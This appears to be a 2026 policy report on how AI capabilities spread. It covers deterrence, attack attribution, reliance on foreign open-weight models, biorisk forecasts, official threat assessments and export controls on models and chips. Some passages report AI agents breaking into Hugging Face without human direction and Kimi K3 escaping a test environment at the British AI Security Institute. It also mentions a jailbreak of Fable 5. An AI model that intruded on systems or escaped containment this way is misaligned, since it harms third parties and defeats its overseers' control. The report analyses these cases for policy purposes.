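*Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents deterrence as a promising alternative to a race for human-level AI, because it would slow both sides down, but warns that it could lead to military escalation and would probably delay progress rather than stop it. It argues that if developers made their projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. The security measures that prevent foreign spies from stealing a model would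 also prevent the milder sabotage on which a stable version of MAIM depends.

The spread of AI makes MAIM harder to apply. The theory suits a world in which a few governments watch a few enormous projects. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can remove the capability by disabling a data centre. Pilz and colleagues argue that new capabilities appear first among the biggest spenders, which gives MAIM some support at the frontier, but the number of projects to watch at any fixed level of capability keeps growing. The theory also has no known test in practice, since no government is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's AI project to prevent that rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

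### Attacks that are harder to trace

Investigators attribute a cyberattack by comparing its tools, servers, targets and working hours with those of earlier attacks. Intelligence services may add intercepted messages or reports from informants. A tool that only one group uses is strong evidence of who was responsible, much stronger than a tool that anyone can download.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that investigators think there is a 50 per cent chance that a certain state carried out an attack. They then find a program that the state's hackers use in 90 per cent of their attacks and other hackers use in 5 per cent of theirs. This discovery raises the probability to about 95 per cent. If the program spreads and other hackers come to use it in 60 per cent of their attacks, the same discovery raises the probability only to 60 per cent.

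Within about three months, spies, extortionists and at least one probable lone thief began using the hacking framework ARTEX. Finding it in a ministry's network is now weak evidence of who put it there. Cheap tools also make more groups capable of a large campaign, so a state can more easily deny its own attacks or blame them on criminals.

AI tools can also make attribution easier. An intruder who types commands by hand may leave few traces of their intentions, but ARTEX's operators wrote their goals into prompts. Investigators who found exposed installations could read those prompts, although a careful group would not leave its installations exposed.

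Speed may be a greater danger than uncertainty. Storm-0940 took control of some organisations' cloud systems in under three hours, but OpenAI discovered only a week after the attack on Hugging Face that its own agents were probably responsible. If the agents had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, and Beijing took MAIM seriously, it could have spent that week believing that the United States had begun deliberate sabotage.

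Governments usually respond to cyberattacks with public accusations, criminal charges or sanctions. These take weeks or months to prepare, which gives investigators time to correct a mistake about who was responsible. No government is publicly known to have retaliated against the wrong country over an AI-assisted attack. The risk of doing so is greatest if an intrusion happens during a military crisis, when leaders may feel they cannot wait.

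### National models built on foreign weights

In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model, with support from the government programme Geniac. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model. The laboratory Abeja built another Geniac-funded model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore's national model, Sea-Lion, is also built on Qwen, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. If countries as wealthy and technically advanced as Japan and Singapore choose to start from Chinese weights, poorer countries have even more reason to do so.

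American companies also use Chinese models heavily, which led two US House committees to investigate. After seven months of work, their Republican chairmen published a report in November 2026 with 12 recommendations, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. These included banning Chinese models from federal systems and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The recommendations had not become law when the newspaper reported on them.

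The committees examined three companies. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, DoorDash has approved several families of Chinese models, and Anysphere built the main model for its programming tool Cursor on one from Moonshot. The committees did not establish that the use of these models had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive data, but they warned that ordinary security tests might miss problems in Chinese models. Uren (2026), writing for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, finds this part of the report vague and suspects that such tests might miss problems in AI systems from any country.

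Uren takes the economic argument more seriously. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through an API, and the committees believe that Beijing is deliberately making other countries dependent. They want the United States to support American open-weight models with public computing power, shared testing facilities and legal access to frontier models for training. Uren thinks this is more promising than further attempts to hold back Chinese laboratories.

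How much power a supplier gains from such dependence is debatable. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. An opinion piece in Homeland Security News Wire argues that an institution able to spread Chinese models abroad could also ration them. Beijing might, for example, give friendly governments earlier access to new versions or more technical help. The article gives no case in which China has withheld an open-weight model to pressure another country.

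Downloaded copies limit this kind of pressure. If relations between Tokyo and Beijing broke down, Rakuten could keep running and modifying its model. DeepSeek first published V3 in December 2024, so the weights Rakuten built on were already more than a year old when its model came out. A government that relies on a closed foreign model is in a weaker position because the supplier can withdraw the whole service, as foreign users learned when access was suspended in June 2026.

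A country with its own copies of a model can still depend on the supplier for improvements. If the next Chinese release stayed closed, Japan and Singapore would have to build on another model, train their own or fall further behind every month. The supplier's leverage therefore depends on how quickly models improve and how many others publish good weights. If several countries released comparable models, withholding one would achieve little. Most of the best open-weight models are currently Chinese, so the committees' proposal for an American alternative would also be useful to other countries.

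Open weights leave a country less exposed to sudden pressure than a closed foreign model would, but owning a copy does not make the country self-sufficient. Many organisations rent open-weight models from hosting companies that can cut them off, and running a large model domestically requires chips that few countries can make. Any hidden flaw or political slant in the original weights can also pass into national models built on them, and will stay there until someone finds it.

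### Military intelligence and targeting

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that the debate about weapons of mass destruction has distracted attention from existing military uses of AI, especially in intelligence, surveillance and the choice of targets. Commercial models learn from large amounts of personal data, and Khlaaf and colleagues fear that armed forces and other groups could use what the models have learned to identify and locate people. They consider limits on computing power or on the release of model weights ineffective against this. Instead, they propose removing personal data from training sets and keeping military systems separate from commercial models.

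The best-known examples that Khlaaf and colleagues give are Gospel and Lavender, systems Israel used to help choose targets in Gaza. They acknowledge that neither is a general-purpose model, so these examples do not show such models spreading. Most of their other examples are products or proposals for the American military, such as a platform that writes targeting reports from public sources.

Some evidence comes from outside the leading AI powers. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military had used commercial AI from Microsoft and OpenAI to sift intelligence, including by transcribing and translating intercepted communications. This makes general-purpose AI part of preparing an attack, even if another system or a person chooses the target. But Israel has an unusually advanced technology industry, so its experience is weak evidence of what a poorer army could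 do. Public evidence of poorer armies using general-purpose models for targeting is scarce, partly because they have strong reasons to keep it secret.

Ordinary models translate and search large archives well, so their use in intelligence work will probably spread quickly. Targeting is more demanding because an army also needs current information about where people are and weapons that can reach them. A confident but wrong answer from a model could still lead an army to kill civilians or hit a neighbouring country's forces, which would give that country a reason to escalate.

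### Which mechanism has the best evidence

The evidence is strongest for dependence on foreign models, because anyone can inspect a model's configuration files and companies have told Congress which models they use. It remains uncertain how much political pressure a supplier could exert, especially on a country that already has copies of the weights.

Fear of rivals and of unknown attackers comes second. Hacking tools have spread between unrelated groups, and a developer has failed for days to recognise an attack by its own agents, so the conditions exist for a dangerous mistake about who launched an attack. Nobody has shown that such a mistake has led one state to attack another. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has weaker support than the concern about attribution because it is still a prediction about projects that do not yet exist.

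Escalation through AI advice comes last, although it has been studied in the most experiments. These experiments show that models can recommend nuclear threats and that small changes in the instructions can alter the recommendation, but they do not show what a president or general would do after reading it. A crisis exercise in which only some expert teams had an AI adviser would reveal more about that than another game between models. It would be worth the expense because escalation caused by AI advice could do far more harm than reliance on a foreign model.

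## Expert forecasts and official threat assessments

A government deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe wants to know how likely one is. Trials, tests and simulated crises each measure one part of the danger, but no experiment can measure that likelihood, so officials rely on judgement. Some experts give numerical forecasts, while official bodies usually express probability in words.

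### A forecast of a human-caused epidemic

The most detailed forecasts are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The Institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people who have done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 78 per cent had a doctorate and 59 per cent knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The Institute asked both groups how likely humans were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028.

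The median expert put the probability at 0.3 per cent for the year. Participants then gave new estimates for 13 imagined advances in AI. The median expert's estimate was 1.5 per cent if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is about troubleshooting experiments, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

In another scenario, where AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25 per cent. It fell to 0.4 per cent when the experts assumed two protections. The first was that developers would keep frontier models closed and guard them against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. The second was that the major economies would require companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders. The lower estimate therefore assumes that there are no open-weight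 frontier models, so it is a mistake to cite it as the effect of DNA screening alone.

The experts' median estimate of the risk was slightly lower if half of non-experts could make influenza virus than if a model did well on a test, though the first scenario ought to be more dangerous. The difference may be noise, but it suggests that people cannot distinguish very finely between probabilities this low.

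### From probability to expected deaths

The expected number of deaths is the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. The Institute's event has a minimum death toll but no maximum, so the result depends on how bad a typical epidemic of this kind would be. The table uses the minimum and two larger tolls, 2.5 million and 10 million, which *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives as its central and upper values for an engineered virus that starts to spread.

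| Scenario | Yearly probability | If 100,000 die | If 2.5 million die | If 10 million die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 300 | 7,500 | 30,000 |
| AI matches the top virologists | 1.5% | 1,500 | 37,500 | 150,000 |
| AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus | 1.25% | 1,250 | 31,250 | 125,000 |
| The same, with closed models and DNA-order screening | 0.4% | 400 | 10,000 | 40,000 |

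Varying the assumed death toll changes the result a hundredfold, while varying the assumption about AI and virologists changes it only fivefold. Even at 1.5 per cent a year, such an epidemic would happen about once in 67 years and kill nobody in the other years, so none of these numbers represents an ordinary year.

Ten years without such an epidemic would do little to show which probability is right. There would be a 97 per cent chance of such a decade if the yearly risk were 0.3 per cent, and an 86 per cent chance if it were 1.5 per cent.

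Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, estimates the narrower risk that one person or a very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. He multiplies the number of people with a given level of education by the share who could make a virus, the share whom nobody would stop, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attempt becomes an epidemic. He then multiplies the result by the likely death toll to get expected deaths.

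He then supposes that AI enables another 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps attackers plan. The yearly probability rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000, with a 90 per cent range of 1,200 to 305,000 for the higher total. These totals come from simulations that vary all the inputs, so they differ from the product of the central values.

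Estimates of expected deaths depend heavily on how many people would want to make a virus, which nobody can measure. Righetti assumes that about 0.3 in a million biologists with a doctorate and the ability to make a virus would try in a given year. If the true rates were ten times as high for every group, expected deaths would also be ten times as high. Eleven reviewers, six experts and five superforecasters, produced similar medians (a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent). Because they were reviewing Righetti's analysis at the time, their agreement is weaker support than eleven separate estimates would have been.

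### After the condition was met

OpenAI's o3 matched a group of top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test by April 2025. Most of the Institute's participants had not expected this until after 2030. Taken literally, their forecast for 2028 should now be 1.5 per cent.

A later survey gives reason to doubt that. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the Institute surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists around the laboratory trial of novices that ended in August 2025. Respondents forecast almost the same event, but it also included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. Accidental leaks counted as well as attacks. The median forecast was again 0.3 per cent, although o3 had already met the condition under which the earlier experts had forecast 1.5 per cent.

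Different people took part, so this is an imperfect test. But people who imagine an AI model outperforming virologists may also imagine a large general increase in danger, then see no such increase when the model arrives. Respondents also disagreed widely around the median. A quarter gave 0.005 per cent or less, and a quarter gave 1 per cent or more, at least 200 times as high.

After learning the results of the trial, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell to 0.2 per cent. The respondents had reason to reconsider, because most had greatly overestimated how many novices with AI would complete the core tasks. The virologists' predictions of the trial's results were the least accurate, with a median of 40 per cent, compared with 16 per cent for the superforecasters. The groups were small, so this ordering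 may be partly due to chance.

Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on a virology test but overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. Experts have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, but that alone doesn't justify scaling up their estimates of harm.

Forecasts also depend on who makes them. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in an earlier tournament run by the Institute generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than specialists did. The exception was natural pathogens, for which the superforecasters' median was 1 per cent and the specialists' was 0.85 per cent. Specialists know more about the subject but may also have chosen it because they were worried. Righetti cites a 2005 survey by the American senator Richard Lugar, in which experts put the chance of a chemical,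 biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 per cent. No such attack killed thousands of people in that time, but insurgents in Iraq set off truck bombs containing chlorine, so whether the experts were too pessimistic depends on what counts as an attack.

There appear to be far fewer published probabilities of war, AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure, or harm from open-weight models. The main judgements on those subjects come from governments and scientific panels.

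### Probability in words

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, published its current forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, in May 2025. The forecast uses a fixed vocabulary in which each term stands for a range of probabilities. American intelligence agencies use a similar scale with slightly different ranges.

| British term | British range | Nearest American range | What the NCSC applied it to |
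|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% or more | 95–99% | AI will keep making parts of break-ins more effective |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | 80–95% | AI hacking tools will reach more states and other groups |
| Likely | 55–75% | 55–80% | Capable open-source models make it easier to build similar models and tools |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | 45–55% | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences don't improve |
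| Unlikely | 25–35% | 20–45% | Someone develops fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 |
| Remote chance | 5% or less | 1–5% | Everyone has access to AI for cyber defence by 2027 |

On this scale, "unlikely" can mean a chance of one in three, though ordinary readers may well take it to mean that something will not happen. Agencies also distinguish likelihood from confidence, which describes how good their evidence is, so an analyst can have high confidence that an attack is unlikely or low confidence that it is likely.

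### Three assessments of hacking

Events since May 2025 have supported the NCSC's forecast that AI hacking tools would spread, and ARTEX is the obvious example. The NCSC's forecast about automation looks less accurate. It expected skilled attackers to remain involved throughout an advanced attack, but in July 2026 OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face without a person directing them to. This comes very close to what the NCSC considered unlikely, meaning a probability of 25 to 35 per cent. One such event doesn't prove the forecast wrong, and the NCSC had warned that technical surprises were likely.

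The NCSC's earlier forecasts are harder to check. In January 2024 it predicted that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. Attackers have used AI since then, but an increase in attacks could have other causes. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC's chief executive said the agency had managed more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and that about 75 per cent were probably linked to states. That count does not separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't.

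*International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, summarises research and makes no specific policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, nominated its advisory panel. Bengio and colleagues concluded that fully autonomous cyberattacks remained limited because AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences", as quoted by TechInformed. Two months later, Mythos Preview carried out AISI's long simulated attack from start to finish. The conclusion was a reasonable reading of the research when the experts wrote it, but a yearly report's findings on hacking can be out of date within months.

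The tone had changed by June 2026, when the heads of the cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). According to CyberScoop, they expected advanced hacking abilities to become widely available within the year even though companies were restricting access. GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits in October fit that expectation fairly well. However, the statement was a call to action, so its timeline of "months" was partly meant to persuade companies to act, and it is too vague to score as a forecast.

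Much of the apparent disagreement comes from timing, since the NCSC wrote before Mythos Preview existed and the Five Eyes agencies wrote afterwards. Both expect AI to help defenders as well as attackers. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in September that AI could do in hours or minutes what had taken attackers hundreds of hours. MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race* reports that he was also arguing for a more technical CIA, so he had a reason to stress the change.

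### Disagreement about weapons

Official views differ more on weapons of mass destruction. Bengio and colleagues find that AI can provide laboratory instructions and help with failed experiments, but see substantial uncertainty about how much this raises real-world risk, according to Inside Privacy. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes that several companies strengthened their safeguards in 2025 as a precaution. The companies had much the same evidence as the scientists, but had to decide whether to release a product while the risk was unconfirmed.

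The U.S. Intelligence Community's (2026) annual threat assessment, published in March, treats AI mainly as a contest with China. It says that AI could aid weapons design and influence cyber operations, and that armed forces have already used it in targeting. But its sections on terrorism, hacking and weapons of mass destruction don't mention AI. The assessment also warns that advances in fields such as synthetic biology and genomic editing could lead to new threats, which it discusses mostly in connection with state programmes.

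In *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* (2026), the journalist Ken Klippenstein interprets this as a sign that the agencies see AI as adding to existing threats, not as a new kind of catastrophe. He counts only three passages about AI's dangers in the whole document. He may be reading too much into an omission, because the assessment concentrates on the most direct threats of the next year and could leave out a danger that the agencies expect in 2028. He also cites a Department of Homeland Security assessment that does list the spread of chemical and biological knowledge among the problems AI creates.

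Members of Congress were more worried in a bipartisan House Intelligence Committee review, published shortly before the 25th anniversary of the 11 September 2001 attacks. One of its recommendations concerns "Black Swan" risks, meaning extreme events that nobody predicted. These include the risk that enemies will gain abilities that used to require far more expertise, according to CBN News' *25 Years After 9/11, New 'Black Swan' Threats Test America's Defenses* (2026). A committee looking for surprises will naturally list more possibilities than analysts ranking next year's threats, and neither document estimates how likely enemies are to gain such abilities.

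### Secret evidence and shared sources

Intelligence agencies intercept messages and recruit informants, so they may know whether a terrorist group is trying to make a weapon with AI. Outsiders can only guess at this term in Righetti's calculation. But the agencies can rarely publish what they know. The NCSC says it combines classified intelligence with industry, academic and public sources, but a reader can't tell which of these supports a particular judgement. The Five Eyes statement does not specifically cite any secret material. The National Interest (2026) praises the American assessment's treatment of cyber threats but criticises it for hedging on specific current operations, where secret knowledge would be most useful to the public.

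Agreement between these bodies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they read one another and the same few company reports. RUSI, for instance, supports its account of criminal AI use by citing reports from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and then the NCSC's judgement, which itself draws on industry knowledge. The Forecasting Research Institute conducted both surveys on epidemics and helped Righetti with a third. In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* found that existing studies of AI and biological risk were at an early stage and often speculative. Experts who made forecasts around that time had little other evidence to use.

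A standard formula shows how much shared errors matter. If *n* people make errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, their average is as informative as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people. If the correlation between the errors of the Institute's 46 experts were 0.5, an invented figure, their average would be about as informative as that of two independent experts, and adding another hundred people from the same workshops would barely improve it.

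Forecasts of events that researchers can observe soon are more useful, because researchers can check them and learn whose judgement to trust. After seeing the trial's results, Parry and colleagues' respondents predicted that 7 per cent of novices with AI would complete the core tasks if researchers repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11 per cent with 2030 models. If a repeat found success rates of 25 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without it, their median forecast of the probability of a major outbreak would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent.

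## Attempts by single countries and companies to limit the spread

The experts who forecast human-caused epidemics estimated a much lower risk if developers kept frontier models closed and governments made DNA suppliers screen their orders. Governments and companies have tried several ways of keeping models, chips and attack tools away from some users. Each attempt is a rough natural experiment that allows a comparison of what happened before and after it. But rivals kept publishing better models, so a control did not necessarily cause the changes that followed it.

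### Encryption in the 1990s

The closest precedent for controlling published code is American policy on encryption. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required the same kind of licence as exporting weapons. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached users abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Printed books did not need a licence, so MIT Press published PGP's code as a book in 1995. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

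The controls had more effect on companies that sold software. American firms could generally export web browsers only with 40-bit encryption keys, which allow about a trillion combinations. In 1995 a French researcher broke one of these keys in eight days by trying combinations on the computers available to him. Many foreign customers therefore had weaker protection than Americans for several years. In 2000 the government dropped most of the controls and let people publish encryption code online after notifying officials. Some of the weak keys stayed in use by accident, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still force many websites to accept them.

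Strong encryption would probably have spread without PGP, because foreign cryptographers could write their own programs and online shops needed encryption. The controls failed to contain the code, but they did delay strong encryption in ordinary commercial products. The comparison fits a hacking framework such as ARTEX well, since one capable programmer can write such a tool, but it fits frontier models less well. Few organisations can train a frontier model, so a government may still influence whether a developer publishes its next one, even though it cannot recall a model already published.

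### How export control law treats a model

Officials can treat an AI model either as software or as technology, which in export law means information needed to develop, produce or use a product. According to SIPRI, the law covers unlisted software if it was "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item, and covers technology only if it is "required" for the item's controlled performance. These tests would probably cover a model trained to steer a missile but not a general chatbot that can also explain how missiles steer.

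Catch-all controls also cover goods and software that are not on control lists if they are destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. These controls work when an exporter knows the customer, but a developer who publishes a model's weights for everyone has no specific customer to check.

Published material usually falls outside export controls, partly for the practical reason that officials work by granting or refusing licences to send something to someone, and they cannot withhold what is already public. In the United States there may also be a constitutional reason. In 1999 an appeals court panel ruled, in a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, that encryption source code was protected speech, although the court later withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case. Programmers read source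 code to exchange ideas, but nobody can read model weights in that way. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

### American rules on weights and chips

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule sorted countries into tiers with different access to advanced chips. It also controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models, with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, but exempted published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a forum essay, argues that this exemption left most open AI development outside the rule.

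The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and BIS withdrew it in November 2026. The withdrawal notice states that the rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The spread of Chinese models in 2025 and 2026 is therefore not evidence of whether controls on weights work. Even if enforced, the rule would have exempted DeepSeek's and Moonshot's weights because the companies published them.

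Controls on chips have lasted longer. In December 2024 BIS extended them to additional advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese models with the most training compute have since used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a fifth of the threshold in the Diffusion Rule. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites this estimate and concludes that China still has less computing power than the United States.

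Yet the best Chinese models remain only months behind. Chinese developers have partly made up for scarce chips with a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of a large model is active at any time. Distillation may also have helped. The chip controls were also incomplete. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China lawfully buys large volumes of advanced AI chips and gets around the controls by renting computing power in the cloud. The evidence therefore covers only incomplete controls, and even their effect is uncertain because nobody knows how large Chinese training runs would have been without them.

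In November 2026, BIS issued a rule to limit access to advanced chips through cloud services. Exporters need a licence to send such chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already served such companies got 90 days to obtain a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. It exempts computing power that customers use only for commercial recommendation systems.

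The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip performs roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second, a company with 750 of them would need about two years to train a model the size of China's largest so far, and more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. But those chips could run about 11 copies of Kimi K3, using the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for each. The rule could therefore slow the training of new Chinese models considerably while barely affecting anyone who wants to run an existing one.

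### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American government has acted directly against a closed model once. On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its strongest model with safeguards for public use. On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Department that required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States and including Anthropic's own employees, could use Fable 5 or the less restricted Mythos 5. The company could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

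*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the letter followed a warning from Amazon's chief executive, who told officials that an Amazon researcher had found a jailbreak for Fable 5 that might help attackers. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration had uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without a jailbreak. It argued that no current safeguard is perfect, so recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if officials treated every company the same way. It accepted, however, that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear process set out in law.

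The Commerce Department had never before treated access to a model as an export. To do so, it relied on its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on rules against diversion to foreign military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). Reddie points out that the weights stay in the United States while customers abroad use the model over the internet, so it is hard to say what has crossed the border. American law also counts giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the former official Chris McGuire recalls that the Biden administration generally left deemed exports out of its controls on emerging technology because of the effect on American business.

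On 26 June the department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 with more safeguards. The suspension showed that a government can cut off a closed model worldwide within hours. It is unknown whether it prevented any harm, because officials never published their evidence. If Anthropic was right about the flaws, attackers lost little. But officials may have known something they did not share with the company, which says the letter gave no details of their concern.

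Attackers soon had substitutes available. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 four days after the letter, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Both companies must have been working on these models for months, so the suspension did not cause the releases, but it may have made the models more attractive. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned at the G7 summit in June that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, this would harm American AI companies as well as the economies that depend on them. Chinese models are cheaper, and their share of business use was already rising before June, so usage figures are not enough to separate the effect of the suspension from that of price.

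Since then the American government has preferred to intervene before release. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government on new frontier models. On 26 June another American developer announced that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and that it had given officials the partners' names. By October the administration had drawn up a framework for such cases but had not published it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls it a de facto licensing system and asks which models it covers, who may see it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. While the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell which releases it delayed or compare those models with others.

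### China's draft controls

China has also considered export controls, although its leading developers publish their models' weights. Its Ministry of Commerce consulted AI and chip companies in July 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the national list of controlled exports. The proposal would ban the export of six and require a licence for the other 17, according to a count by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

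The proposed bans include AI tools that generate malicious code and alter it to avoid detection, if they reach certain performance levels and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps find vulnerabilities would need only a licence, since defenders use it too. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the commerce ministry's concern that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could acquire such tools. Because China's ruling party owns the newspaper, the article is good evidence of the official reason but does not show that there were no others. The package also covers solar and drug technologies in which China has a commercial lead, which suggests that protecting industry was another motive.

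A developer would also need a licence to export the weights, source code or other core technology of a leading model. The draft sets three alternative thresholds:

- at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten for some capability, according to public evaluations

No released Chinese model is estimated to have passed the first threshold, and ChinaTalk counts only four above the second, including Kimi K3. The size limit would soon cover more models, since Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, but a developer could keep a model just under 2 trillion. The third threshold is vague enough to cover almost any successful model, because the draft does not name a ranking and rankings disagree.

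The draft exempts technology that is already public, including published weights. For other open-source exports, the ministry promises quick procedures such as automatic licences. According to ChinaTalk, companies have an incentive to publish large models before the rules become final. Under both the American and Chinese rules, a developer may need a licence to send weights privately to one foreign customer, but not if the weights are already public.

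The two governments disagree about online services. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a company would need a licence to put a restricted Chinese model on servers abroad, but foreigners would not need permission to use the model through an app or API. The June letter to Anthropic treated this kind of online use as an export.

| How a foreign user gets the model | US rule of January 2025, never enforced | US letter of June 2026 | Chinese draft of October 2026 |
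|---|---|---|---|
| Weights already public | Exempt | Not relevant, since both models were closed | Exempt |
| Private transfer of weights | Licence for advanced closed models, with exceptions | Licence | Licence above any of the three thresholds |
| Online service | Not covered | Licence | Not covered |

One part of the Chinese package took effect immediately, and since 16 October companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies with the ministry beforehand. Six days later, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open releases and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Through registration, officials learn of a release before publication, while they can still object, although the requirement itself does not ban releases.

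The proposed bans and licences were still a draft on 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) appeared. Any effect so far must come from registration or from companies anticipating the rules.

### What companies hold back

Some Chinese companies seem to have become more cautious. Ding and Anderson, journalists who surveyed releases in November 2026, found that Tencent had reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot had taken a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba launched the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without releasing its weights. Ding and Anderson link these decisions to the government's October proposal.

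The timing fits, but so do other explanations. Alibaba had already kept an earlier flagship, Qwen3-Max, behind an API in 2025, before any such proposal, and a company earns more from a model that customers cannot run themselves. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, gave a different reason for caution, saying that models would soon be good enough at hacking and biology to do harm. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 had also recently broken out of a test environment at the British AI Security Institute, although it did not try to enter other organisations' websites.

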